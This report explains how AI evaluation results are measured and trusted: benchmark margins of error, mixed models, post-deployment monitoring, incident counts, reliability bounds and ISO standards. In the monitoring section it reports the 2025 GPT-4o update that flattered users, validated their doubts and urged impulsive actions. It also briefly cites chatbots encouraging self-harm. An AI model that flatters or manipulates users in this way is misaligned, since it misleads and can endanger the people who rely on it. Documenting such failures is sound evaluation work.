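The formulas so far assume that the questions are independent. If the hospital's 198 messages came from only 20 patients, they would not be independent, because a chatbot that misunderstands a patient once will probably do so again. Many benchmarks also contain groups of related questions. Some ask several questions about one passage of text, and others translate one question into many languages. On DROP, a reading test, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by assuming independence.

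*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how much scores vary when test problems share templates. It used GSM-Symbolic, which turns school maths problems into templates and generates many variants of each. Qiu repeatedly picked 100 problems and recorded a small maths model's score. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. The usual 95% confidence interval was about as wide in both cases, but with ten templates it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

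A textbook correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (*V* − 1)*ρ*, where *V* is the number of problems from each source and *ρ* measures how alike the results from one source are. With ten variants and Qiu's estimate of 0.74 for *ρ*, the multiplier is 7.7, so the 100 problems provide about as much information as 13 unrelated ones. The loss of information can be much smaller. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks from 12 software projects, results within a project were only slightly alike, and 40 tasks from two projects provided about as much information as 26 picked at random.

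A test concentrated on a handful of sources contains too little information to correct its margins, so Qiu estimated *ρ* from earlier results and widened the margins accordingly. This brought the margins' success rate on the maths problems back to between 93% and 98%.

### Mixed models

Averaging treats every question alike. AI 800-3 proposes using a generalised linear mixed model (GLMM) instead, as other sciences have long done. A GLMM is a statistical model of the test results, not of the AI system's internal workings.

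In its simplest form, a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM) calculates the chance of a right answer, *p*, from the system's ability and the question's difficulty: log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = ability − difficulty. If average difficulty is set at zero, a system with an ability of 1.4 has an 80% chance of answering an average question correctly. Its chance is 60% on a question one unit harder and 92% on a question one unit easier.

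In a generalised linear mixed model, "linear" means that the influences add up. "Generalised" means that the model converts that sum to a probability, which keeps the result between 0 and 100%. "Mixed" means that the model handles systems and questions differently. It estimates a separate ability for each system, because those are the systems a buyer might choose. It treats the questions as a sample from a larger pool, and usually assumes that the difficulties in the pool follow a bell curve. Averaging a system's chance of success over that curve gives its generalised accuracy, which covers questions in the pool that nobody has asked it.

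A GLMM can give a narrower margin of error than averaging because it uses all the systems' answers together to estimate how hard each question is. It also assumes that question difficulty follows a bell curve, which can narrow the margin much as adding questions would. If that assumption is badly wrong, the margin will be wrong too.

### NIST's study of 22 models

Keller and colleagues compared the methods on simulated data, where they knew the right answer, and on the results of 22 leading language models. The results came from three widely used benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry), BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in many languages).

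On GPQA-Diamond, all the methods gave similar scores but quite different margins of error. For benchmark accuracy, the common √*n* formula gave much wider margins than a method that made proper use of repeated runs. For generalised accuracy, the √*n* formula was valid but gave the widest margins. Averaging over repeated runs narrowed them, and the GLMM narrowed them further. With well-chosen assumptions, an evaluator can get a more precise answer from the same data. The choice of method matters more to a buyer comparing models with nearly equal scores than to one comparing models 20 points apart.

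The GLMM also estimated how hard each question was. Chemistry questions were harder for the 22 models than physics or biology questions. The difficulty labels assigned by the question writers were poor predictors of difficulty for the models. Questions labelled as hard for undergraduates, hard for graduates and suitable for experts all had about the same typical difficulty. NIST suggests that different things may be hard for people and for language models, or that the labels may be wrong even for people. An evaluator who uses the labels to select questions for an "expert-level" test could end up with one that is no harder for a model than the undergraduate version. Evaluators can also use these difficulty estimates to find individual questions that need checking, for instance because the answer key is wrong.

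Two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard show that the same average can hide different kinds of variation. "Penguins in a Table" consists of word problems about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies" tests whether a model can tell if an argument is logically valid. A group of the models averaged about 83% on both. Their results varied more from one question to another on the penguin task, which gives it a larger *B*, and varied more between repeated answers to the same question on the fallacy task, which gives it a larger *W*.

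This affects how an evaluator should spend money. Suppose each task had 200 questions, with *B* at 0.12 and *W* at 0.02 for the penguins, and *B* at 0.04 and *W* at 0.10 for the fallacies. These figures are invented but fit the pattern. One run of either task would give a generalised margin of 5.2 points. Ten runs would reduce it to 3.1 points for the fallacies but only to 4.8 for the penguins, so the evaluator would do better to write new questions for the penguin task. The difference also matters to users, who can plan around a model that keeps failing on the same questions.

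### Fewer than 20 data points

Some tests can't have hundreds of questions because one agent task can use hundreds of dollars' worth of computing, and expert-written tasks are expensive to produce. The usual margin of error is unreliable on small tests. If an agent succeeds at all 20 tasks, the standard formula gives a standard error of zero, as though the agent could never fail.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 small tests with known true accuracies to check how often the usual margins of error contained the true value. Even with 100 questions, 95% margins did so only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. They recommend two replacements that are just as easy to calculate. One is the Wilson interval, a formula from 1927. The other is a simple Bayesian interval, which starts from a stated assumption about which accuracies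 are plausible (the prior) and updates it with the results. For 20 successes out of 20, both give a range from about 84% to nearly 100%. That range reflects the uncertainty of so small a test, but it is too wide to reveal much about rare failures.

HiBayES, a method and software package from UK AISI, is designed to extract more information from small tests by using the structure of their results. Test results usually come in layers: repeated runs of a task, tasks within a subject area, and subject areas within a benchmark. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) combine a generalised linear mixed model (GLMM) with Bayesian priors and use data from each layer to inform estimates for the others, which they call partial pooling. They say this gives stable estimates even with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation.

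An agent that handles hospital paperwork might succeed about 60% of the time in most areas, but in only two of ten attempts at booking appointments. The estimate from those attempts alone is a 20% success rate. If the results from the other areas count for as much as ten further attempts at 60%, the estimate becomes (2 + 6)/20, or 40%. With 20 successes in 100 attempts, the same outside evidence would raise the estimate only to 24%. HiBayES estimates how much weight to give the other areas from how much the areas differ, together with a prior about how much they are likely to differ, rather than fixing it in advance.

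HiBayES gives a range of plausible values for a model's score, with a probability attached to each. This helps when a company's safety policy depends on a threshold. Luettgau and colleagues imagine a rule that a model becomes a concern once it correctly answers 25% of a set of dangerous questions. A score of 24.9% or 25.1% doesn't show which side of the threshold the model is on if the score could have been 20% or 30% on another day. An evaluator using HiBayES can report the probability that the model is over the threshold, and decision-makers can then decide how much risk to accept.

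They also apply the method to GAIA, the assistant tasks that Rabanser and colleagues used, with four models and about ten attempts per task. On most tasks, a model either succeeded every time or failed every time. A statistical model that gave each task its own chance of success fit these results much better than one that didn't. It also indicated that longer reasoning improved results, although OpenAI's o1 got no clear benefit on hard tasks. For tasks like these, *W* is close to zero, so an evaluator learns more from new tasks than from further attempts at old ones.

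The argument that HiBayES works on very small tests is stronger than the evidence. The paper's GAIA data contain 11,650 attempts, and it doesn't check its estimates against known true values, which Bowyer and colleagues did for theirs. The prior also has more influence when there are fewer data. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning, while the prior implied that two such areas would typically differ by only a few points. Thousands of answers easily outweighed the prior, but with ten answers in each area it would have pulled the two estimates much closer together. Luettgau and colleagues reply to this sort of objection that a stated prior is open to criticism, whereas the assumptions in conventional methods are hidden. That is a fair defence only if evaluators publish their priors and show how changing them affects the results.

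They treat two models as equivalent if the range for one lies entirely inside the range for the other, a rule that needs more caution. When there is little data on one model, its range may be wide enough to contain the other's even if the models differ. It is safer to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, and then check whether the whole range for the difference falls below it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses equivalence tests of this kind.

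### What a margin leaves out

Mixed models and priors make estimates more precise by adding assumptions, some of which change what the result means. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) points out that many models of ability give more weight to questions that better separate strong systems from weak ones. Two systems with the same accuracy can then receive different ability scores, depending on which questions they got wrong, so a buyer who reads "ability" as "percentage correct" will misunderstand the report.

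A margin covers only the kinds of variation the evaluator included in the calculation. Generalised accuracy extends only to questions like those in the test, so the hospital's margin wouldn't cover a children's ward if all 198 messages came from adults. The prompt and the AI judge that grades the answers can also vary. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Solomon Messing found in 2026 that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small.

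When agents are tested, the software around the model can affect the reliability of the results more than the number of tasks does. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applied mixed-effects statistical models to 22 agent benchmarks and scored the reliability of rankings from 0 to 1, where 1 means that a new round of testing would produce the same order. Rankings of complete systems, meaning a model with its particular software, scored between 0.94 and 0.99. Rankings of the underlying models scored between 0.15 and 0.84, because a model that did well with one piece of software might do poorly with another, and most of the benchmarks in the main dataset had tried only two or three. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by less than 0.1, while spreading the same number of tasks over nine different benchmarks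 would raise it from 0.44 to an estimated 0.75. PYMNTS reports that NIST similarly warned against reading too much into early results from its new programme of tests on secret data, because the first version covers few datasets and tasks.

A margin of error does not account for a test that measures the wrong thing. If the answer key is wrong, every run repeats the error, and averaging the runs only makes the wrong score more precise. If the company's 92% had come from 10,000 licensing-exam questions, its margin would be about half a point, but the hospital would know no more than before about whether its patients would be safe.

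## Evidence from systems in use

A margin of error applies only to messages like those in the test. If the hospital opens its chatbot to the public, patients will soon send other kinds. Some will ask about a drug that went on sale last week, some will paste in a relative's scan report, and some will come back every night for reassurance. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) gives similar reasons why testing before release has limits: the data change, users adapt to the system, and new uses appear.

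OpenAI ran into these limits in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The update did well on OpenAI's test sets, and the small group of users who tried it first seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and released the update. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the release was complete on a Friday and that the problem was clear by Sunday. The model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, and it has since started adding sycophancy to its release tests. It also admitted that it had not fully recognised how many people now asked ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which is hard to learn except from real use.

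Post-deployment monitoring means collecting and analysing evidence about a system while it is in use. It can show what people ask the system and, with more effort, what happens to them afterwards. But users encounter each fault before monitoring detects it, so monitoring can't replace testing before release.

### Six things to monitor

In March 2026, NIST published a guide, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). It sorts monitoring into six somewhat overlapping categories. The table illustrates them with invented faults in the hospital's chatbot.

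| Category | What it checks | Data the hospital would need | A fault it might find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Recent replies, with doctors' verdicts on them | The chatbot recommends a dose that a new guideline has lowered |
| Operations | Whether the service is consistent across its infrastructure | Response times, error logs, and the server and version behind each reply | Replies get worse whenever a backup server takes over |
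| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Whole conversations, surveys and interviews | Patients read "probably harmless" as permission to skip an appointment |
| Security | Weaknesses to attack and misuse | Records of suspicious requests and of the chatbot's access to other systems | A stranger gets the chatbot to reveal someone's appointment |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws, standards and terms of use | A list of the rules, and records of what the system and supplier did | The supplier keeps messages for longer than the contract allows |
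| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people's lives | Health records and surveys from the whole region, including non-users | Fewer people with chest pain call an ambulance |

The GPT-4o episode belongs mainly under human factors. A case from August 2025 shows why operations need separate attention. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that a routing fault sent about 0.8% of requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts. A routine change on August 29 made the fault worse, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users repeatedly got poor replies while others noticed nothing. Two other faults overlapped with this one. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and users' complaints prompted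 the investigation. A sound test result for the model would not have protected users, because the faults were in the infrastructure.

### What practitioners told NIST

Rao and colleagues drafted their categories from 23 papers, helped by three language models that sorted the abstracts. NIST then held three online workshops in April and May 2025. The first two brought together 33 officials from federal agencies and 26 outside experts, and the third had 157 participants from NIST's AI Consortium. These figures add up to 216 people, but the paper also gives a total of "over 250". Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks, along with passages from a collection that had grown to 87 papers.

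AI 800-4 lists what practitioners found difficult in mid-2025. It does not test which monitoring methods work or measure how common each problem is. Nobody recorded the workshops, so the quotations come from notes. The literature search stopped in June 2025, nine months before publication.

The catalogue separates gaps (neglected areas), barriers (known obstacles) and open questions. Three gaps affect all six categories. The first is a lack of trusted guidelines. Participants were often unsure what to measure or what to do after an alarm. The second is that the people who monitor a system often can't see inside the model or find out what data went into it. The third is that little information passes between the companies that build models and those that use them. Human factors had the longest list of specific gaps, including how people change their behaviour as they use a system. That topic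 also took up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues read as a possible sign that researchers have neglected it.

Barriers to monitoring include cost, a shortage of qualified staff, competitive pressure to release quickly, and suppliers who add features faster than customers can work out how to monitor them. Basic questions also remain open. Who should monitor, and who has to fix the problems they find? How often should they check, and what should trigger a new evaluation? How does monitoring differ from an audit?

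*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) suggests that the developer should track changes in the model and the stability of the service, while the organisation that adopts the product monitors the safety of its users. This would suit the hospital, provided that each side tells the other what it finds. Few organisations seem to pay outsiders to monitor systems after deployment. Pratt, in *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?*, reports that assurance firms at a summit in Glasgow said clients request post-deployment monitoring less than any other service.

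### Logs, samples and alarms

Most monitoring starts with logs. For each message, the hospital would record the time, the patient's words, the reply, the version of the model and of its instructions, and any documents or tools the chatbot used. Without the version, nobody can connect a run of bad replies to an update. Investigators need such details to find the cause of a failure, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public incident databases don't contain them. If the product combines services from several companies, each company may hold only part of the log. The log also doesn't record what happens to patients afterwards, such as whether someone the chatbot told to wait until morning got worse overnight.

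Human reviewers can estimate a failure rate from logs. The hospital draws messages at random and has doctors grade the replies against criteria set in advance. Two doctors grade some of the same replies to check that they agree. Random sampling avoids the bias of feedback forms, which attract mostly unhappy users. The hospital may also review extra messages that mention, say, chest pain, but it must then leave these out of the overall rate or give them less weight. Sampling is poor at finding rare failures. If one reply in 1,000 is dangerous and doctors review 200 a day, they can expect to see one dangerous reply every five days. A language model can grade far more replies, but doctors must keep checking its grades.

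Automatic alarms monitor messages that nobody reads. Engineers pick a baseline period and calculate, for example, the share of messages about fever and the share of replies that refer the patient to a doctor. They recalculate these figures every day and investigate if one moves beyond a set limit. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, distinguishes data drift, in which the inputs change, from concept drift, in which the relationship between inputs and correct outputs changes. A flu outbreak causes data drift, while a guideline that lowers the safe dose of a drug causes concept drift.

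Engineers often don't have the correct answers while a system is running, so they use changes in its inputs and outputs as a proxy for changes in its performance. This can raise false alarms and miss real failures. A flu outbreak changes what patients ask a medical chatbot, which can set off an alarm even if the chatbot handles flu well. If a new guideline changes the advice on a drug, patients may ask about it in the same words as before and get the same replies, so no alarm sounds even though the replies are now wrong.

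*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out that the right limit for an alarm depends on how much harm false alarms and late detection would each do. Twenty daily checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, will produce one false alarm a day on average, and staff may soon ignore the alarms. Small declines are hard to detect even with graded replies. To have a four-in-five chance of noticing that the share of acceptable replies has fallen from 80% to 77%, the hospital needs about 2,900 graded replies from before the change and as many from after it.

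### Field studies and incident reports

A field study can follow patients after they close the chat window. Researchers might offer the chatbot at some clinics and not at others for six months, then compare emergency admissions and interview patients. This could reveal effects that don't appear in any single conversation, such as patients gradually ceasing to call the nurse's phone line. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends long studies at several sites to learn about such cumulative effects. But these studies are slow to start and to run. One participant in NIST's workshops complained that months can pass before an organisation approves even a study that is exempt from the usual rules on human subjects. If the supplier replaces the model halfway through, the results combine data from two versions, and patients may no longer be using either by the time the results come out.

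Incident reports come from people who noticed something went wrong, so they can reveal kinds of failure that nobody thought to test for. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, held 1,200 incidents in October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). The same paper adds that reports can appear days or months after the event. Reports also over-represent sudden and visible harm. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that emotional dependence and other slow harms rarely produce a single event that someone could report.

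The most serious weakness of incident counts is that they have no denominator. If reports about chatbots double in a year, chatbots may have become more dangerous, twice as many people may be using them, or journalists may be paying more attention. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) try to separate these explanations in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. Their main example is how often chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when US users sought support. A search of the AI Incident Database found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, which looks like a sixfold rise.

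Mengesha and colleagues then estimated the number of such conversations from user numbers and from OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The estimate rose from 4 million conversations in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. The estimated number with a bad response rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but their share of the total fell from 60% to 33%. After allowing for the roughness of the inputs, they found only a 59% probability that use had grown while harm per conversation had fallen.

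Even that figure depends less on monitoring than it seems to. To estimate the number of bad responses, the researchers multiplied the number of conversations by failure rates OpenAI had published for its own models on "challenging" conversations, and assumed that other companies' chatbots did equally well. The improvement they found is therefore largely OpenAI's result, extended to the whole market. An independent check would need a sample of real conversations from several companies.

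Self-driving cars have a better denominator, miles driven. A company that drives more will tend to report more crashes, even if its cars are just as safe, and US regulators collect crash reports without the mileage needed to correct for this. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these reports with a study that compared crashes over 7.14 million driverless miles by Waymo's cars with benchmarks for human drivers. Such a comparison also has to match the roads and driving conditions. Severe crashes are so rare that showing a difference in them takes hundreds of millions of miles.

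For a chatbot, the equivalent of mileage is the number of conversations of the relevant kind, which the public rarely knows. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends getting denominators from the organisations that use a system, and recording near misses as well as harm. For the hospital, a near miss might be a dangerous reply that a nurse corrected in time.

### Thirty thousand clean cases

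Suppose the hospital wants to show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the chatbot's replies are dangerous. Its doctors check *n* replies and find no dangerous ones. If the true rate of dangerous replies is *p* and the replies are independent, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. If the true rate were any higher, the doctors would have had a more than 95% chance of finding at least one dangerous reply.

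Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for a small *p* gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For a bound of 1 in 10,000, *n* has to be about 30,000.

A bound of about 1 in 10,000 requires 30,000 checked cases. At 1,000 cases a day and two minutes a case, that takes a month and 1,000 hours of doctors' time. If the supplier changes the model every two weeks, each version gets only 14,000 checked cases, enough for a bound of about 1 in 4,700, before the count starts again with the next version. A bound of 1 in 1,000 is still achievable because it takes only three days, but a bound of 1 in 100,000 would take ten months.

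The figure of 30,000 assumes that the doctors find no dangerous replies and overlook none. If they find one, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and they need about 47,000 cases to make the same claim. If they overlook one dangerous reply in five, they need 37,500 cases in which they find none.

Real cases are also seldom independent. Even a large set of messages from one summer month contains few of the winter illnesses that might expose a fault. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use the example of a nuclear power plant's safety system to show that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic. When tests are dependent, software whose true failure rate is too high can still be very likely to complete a long period of testing without failing.

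The hospital could finish within two weeks by checking about 2,150 cases a day, probably with a language model as the first reader. It could also ask the supplier to keep each version in service longer, though that would delay improvements.

### What carries over after an update

Discarding all earlier evidence seems wasteful if the new version is much like the old one. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, look for a way to count part of it. In their example, a self-driving car has completed up to 1,000 winter driving scenarios without a failure and must now be assessed for summer. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. Under deliberately cautious assumptions, the 1,000 winter scenarios count as about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. The car's software stays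 the same throughout, and the researchers leave updates to future work. Earlier evidence might count for less after a change of language model than after a change of season.

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) deal with new software in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*. Suppose the old chatbot is known to fail once in 10,000 replies, and an assessor is 90% sure that the new version is no worse. That leaves a 10% chance that it is worse, with no limit on how much worse. In the most pessimistic case it fails every time, which makes the expected failure rate just over 10%. A modest number of tests will rule out anything that bad, but they must be run on the new version.

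Littlewood and colleagues also show that even an assessor who is certain the new version is at least as good as the old one can't treat the old version's record as if it belonged to the new one. For example, an update might improve a chatbot by reducing a fault from one reply in ten to one in 5,000. A run of 1,000 tests would almost certainly have exposed the old fault but will probably miss the new one. Finding no faults in those tests is therefore less reassuring than a calculation based on the old record would suggest.

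The tools for producing evidence carry over to a new version better than the results do. The hospital keeps its messages, grading criteria, trained reviewers and list of past failures. It can run the old messages through both versions and compare each pair of replies. This is less useful for long conversations, because a different first reply would have changed what the patient wrote next. Evidence about an unchanged part, such as a filter that blocks any dose above a fixed limit, can also remain valid.

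However, it isn't always obvious what has changed. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the problem to three changes that affected Claude Code and two related products. Developers who connected to the models directly were unaffected. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's own tests missed all three changes. Its staff were using different builds from the public, one fault appeared only in stale sessions, and the tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality. A customer who checked only whether the model was the same would also have missed the changes.

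Anthropic now plans to release changes gradually. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a similar approach for self-driving cars, in which the scale of each stage depends on the safe operation so far. Gradual release exposes fewer people to a new fault, but evidence also accumulates more slowly. If the hospital sends a tenth of its 1,000 daily messages to the new version, it collects 1,400 cases in two weeks, enough for a bound of only about 1 in 470.

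### Privacy and commercial secrecy

Patients tell a medical chatbot things they might not tell their families, and the hospital can't review its replies unless someone reads the conversations. But privacy rules can make faults harder to reproduce, as Anthropic's did during the faults of August 2025 by limiting its engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

Removing names only partly protects people, because times and details can still identify them. Summaries of many conversations protect people better but lose information. Rao and colleagues give the example of Clio, an Anthropic tool for studying how people use Claude, which can't establish for certain what a user intended. The hospital could keep all its logs in-house, but then the supplier wouldn't see the failures it needs to fix.

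Commercial secrecy also makes it harder for suppliers and their customers to combine their evidence. A supplier knows what it changed and how many people use the model, while a hospital knows what happened to its patients. Suppliers worry about trade secrets and lawsuits, and their promises to other business customers may prevent them from sharing logs. Pratt lists fear of exposing proprietary systems as one reason demand for independent assurance is low. Lin and colleagues describe a related problem with the Waymo study. Waymo had the mileage that made the study possible, but it also had an interest in the result. Lin and colleagues ask for open definitions and methods, and for independent replication where feasible, but they don't dismiss such studies.

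Customers who keep their own logs depend less on the supplier. InfoQ reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the tool had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing code straight away. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all of her analysis, but the symptoms match closely. Regulators can demand some monitoring data by law, and auditors of leading AI companies may negotiate continuous access. The hospital has to rely on its contract, which should at least require notice of every change and a version number in every log entry.

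## How technical standards are written, and attempts to write them faster

A technical standard puts agreed requirements, methods or terms into one published document that any contract can cite. A contract protects only the hospital that signs it. If every hospital had to draft its own clauses on version numbers and test results, suppliers would face hundreds of different demands, and small hospitals would probably have to accept whatever the supplier offered. Most standards are voluntary unless a contract or a law makes them binding.

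ISO and the IEC write international standards for information technology through a joint committee called JTC 1. One of its subcommittees, SC 42, covers AI. The voting members are national standards bodies, such as the UK's BSI.

### From proposal to publication

Suppose BSI wants an international standard for testing medical chatbots. According to the AI Standards Hub, a UK information service, any standards body will first want to know that the work is necessary and within the body's scope, and that people are available to do it. The proposal then goes through six stages, listed in the table from ISO's summary of its voting rules. "Participating members" are the countries that have signed up to take an active part in the committee.

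| Stage | What happens | What it takes to move on | Length of vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Participating members vote on whether to start | A simple majority, with at least five members nominating experts | 3 months |
| Preparation | A working group of experts writes successive drafts | Consensus among the experts | No national vote |
| Committee | Participating members comment and vote on one or more drafts | Consensus on the technical content | Varies |
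| Enquiry | All ISO members comment and vote | Two-thirds of participating members in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | 3 months |
| Approval | All ISO members vote yes or no on the final text | The same majorities as at enquiry | 2 months |
| Publication | ISO's central office publishes the standard | | |

Countries nominate the experts in the working group, but the experts act as individuals. The ISO/IEC Directives, the two bodies' joint rulebook, define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on important points from any major interest. Consensus doesn't have to be unanimous, so a chatbot company can't veto a proposed test it dislikes, but the committee has to consider the company's objection and try to resolve it.

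A draft needs a large majority to pass the enquiry stage. If 30 participating members and ten other countries vote, at least 20 of the participating members must vote in favour, and no more than ten of the 40 votes can be against. If the participating members split 20 to 10, a single "no" from any of the other countries would send the draft back to the committee.

The three fixed-length votes take eight months in total. Drafting and dealing with comments take up most of the remaining time. Projects have usually had three years, or two if accelerated. A list of new projects from ISO (2026), for example, shows a 36-month timeframe for a standard on charging connections for electric vehicles. The timeframe starts only when members approve the proposal, according to ISO's planning chart. A committee can skip the final vote if the enquiry succeeds, according to a guide for delegates from ISO (2020),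 but this shortens the closing steps only from about 20 weeks to about 16 in the planning chart.

ISO and the IEC have recently tried to speed up standards writing. On October 5, 2026, a single rulebook replaced their separate supplements, as Rossi (2026) had told committees it would in *Upcoming Publication of a Single Aligned Edition of the ISO/IEC Directives*. *Updated ISO/IEC Directives*, a commentary by a long-standing member of the JTC 1 subcommittee on security, explains that the new rules tighten the timescales. For example, committees must finish preliminary work on an idea within 24 months or lose the project. Even so, a project that took the full 24 months, followed by a three-month vote and a 36-month timeframe, would take more than five years.

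Members review a published standard at least every five years and vote to keep, revise or withdraw it. A revision goes through much the same stages as a new standard.

The slow process has benefits. A test that suits hospitals in one country may be useless in another where patients describe symptoms differently, and the three-month enquiry gives people there time to notice. National bodies circulate the draft for comment at home, so nurses or patients' groups can object before the text is final. The high majorities make it hard for one company or country to write rules that favour its own products. Once the standard is published, a laboratory can buy equipment and train staff without worrying that the requirements will soon change.

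These benefits depend on who takes part. NIST notes that AI standards need many kinds of expertise that standards committees don't usually include. A patients' charity may find it hard to send someone to three years of meetings, while a large technology company can pay an employee to attend them all.

### Four kinds of standard

AI standards serve different purposes. Some set terminology. ISO/IEC 22989, for instance, defines basic AI terms so that a supplier and a hospital mean the same thing when they use them.

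A management system standard describes how an organisation should run its work, including who is responsible, how it assesses risks and what records it keeps. A test method standard describes how to measure something so that two laboratories can compare results. ISO/IEC TS 4213, from 2022, describes how to measure the performance of systems that sort inputs into categories, such as a tool that marks CVs as suitable or unsuitable. It is a technical specification, which ISO and the IEC publish when a subject isn't ready for a full standard. It is of little use for testing a chatbot that replies in free text.

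A performance threshold sets how good a result has to be. The kettle standard sets thresholds, such as a maximum surface temperature, and specifies how to test for them. Agreed thresholds are still rare for general-purpose AI.

A buyer usually needs a standard to set both a test method and a pass mark. If a standard described how to grade a chatbot's replies but set no pass mark, a hospital buying the chatbot would have to decide for itself whether a score of 80% was good enough. If the standard instead required 95% of replies to be acceptable but didn't say how to collect the test messages, a supplier could choose easy ones.

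### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

The best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, is a management system standard published in December 2023. It requires an organisation to adopt a policy on AI, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its systems, set objectives, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. It sets no minimum accuracy or maximum rate of dangerous replies. Each organisation chooses its own objectives within the standard's requirements.

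Suppose two companies sell medical chatbots. One aims for acceptable replies to 95% of messages and the other for 70%. Both write the target down, measure their results every month, discuss them at management meetings and record their response to any shortfall. Both could earn the certificate, although patients would be much better off with the first chatbot. A certifier can check that a company measures its performance, and may find a 70% target hard to justify for a medical product, but the standard sets no minimum target.

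A certificate also covers only the parts of a company within its scope, so a company may have certified the department that builds its scheduling software and left out the one that builds the chatbot. Management system certificates normally last three years, with yearly checks in between. If the supplier changes the model every two weeks, it will release about 78 versions in that time, and the certifier may not examine any version's replies.

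This independence from particular versions also makes a management system standard attractive for a technology that changes quickly. A supplier with a working process for testing updates is more likely to notice a bad one, whichever model it uses. The hospital still has to ask for the chatbot's own test results, the scope of the certificate, and the targets the company set itself.

More firms can now issue such certificates. O'Bannon (2026), in *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard*, reports that the accounting firm Aprio gained accreditation in July 2026. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the certifiers themselves.

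### How fast the technology moves

The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI systems, produces the most widely quoted measure of how fast AI is advancing. The measure, called the time horizon, is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent has a 50% chance of completing. METR explains the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Skilled people attempt software, machine learning and cyber security tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. An agent makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success, *p*, to the human time, *t*. In its simplest form the curve is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* log *t*, where *a* and *b* are estimated from the results. The agent's time horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* is 50%.

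In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on newer and harder tasks, and estimates that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months. If in March 2025 ISO members had approved a proposal for a standard on testing software agents, the standard would be due in March 2028, after the usual three years of writing. The rise from one hour to 27 would have happened in the first 20 months.

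METR's own tests have also become outdated quickly. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January and warned that few of them were too hard for the latest models. On May 8, just over three months later, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set. One ISO enquiry vote takes about as long. This is more direct evidence of a mismatch than the growth in the horizon, because it compares how long a test lasts with the time needed to agree on one.

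The one-hour and 27-hour results come from different tasks, however, so the ratio between them is only a rough measure of progress. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a time horizon of 27 hours doesn't mean that an agent works unattended for 27 hours.

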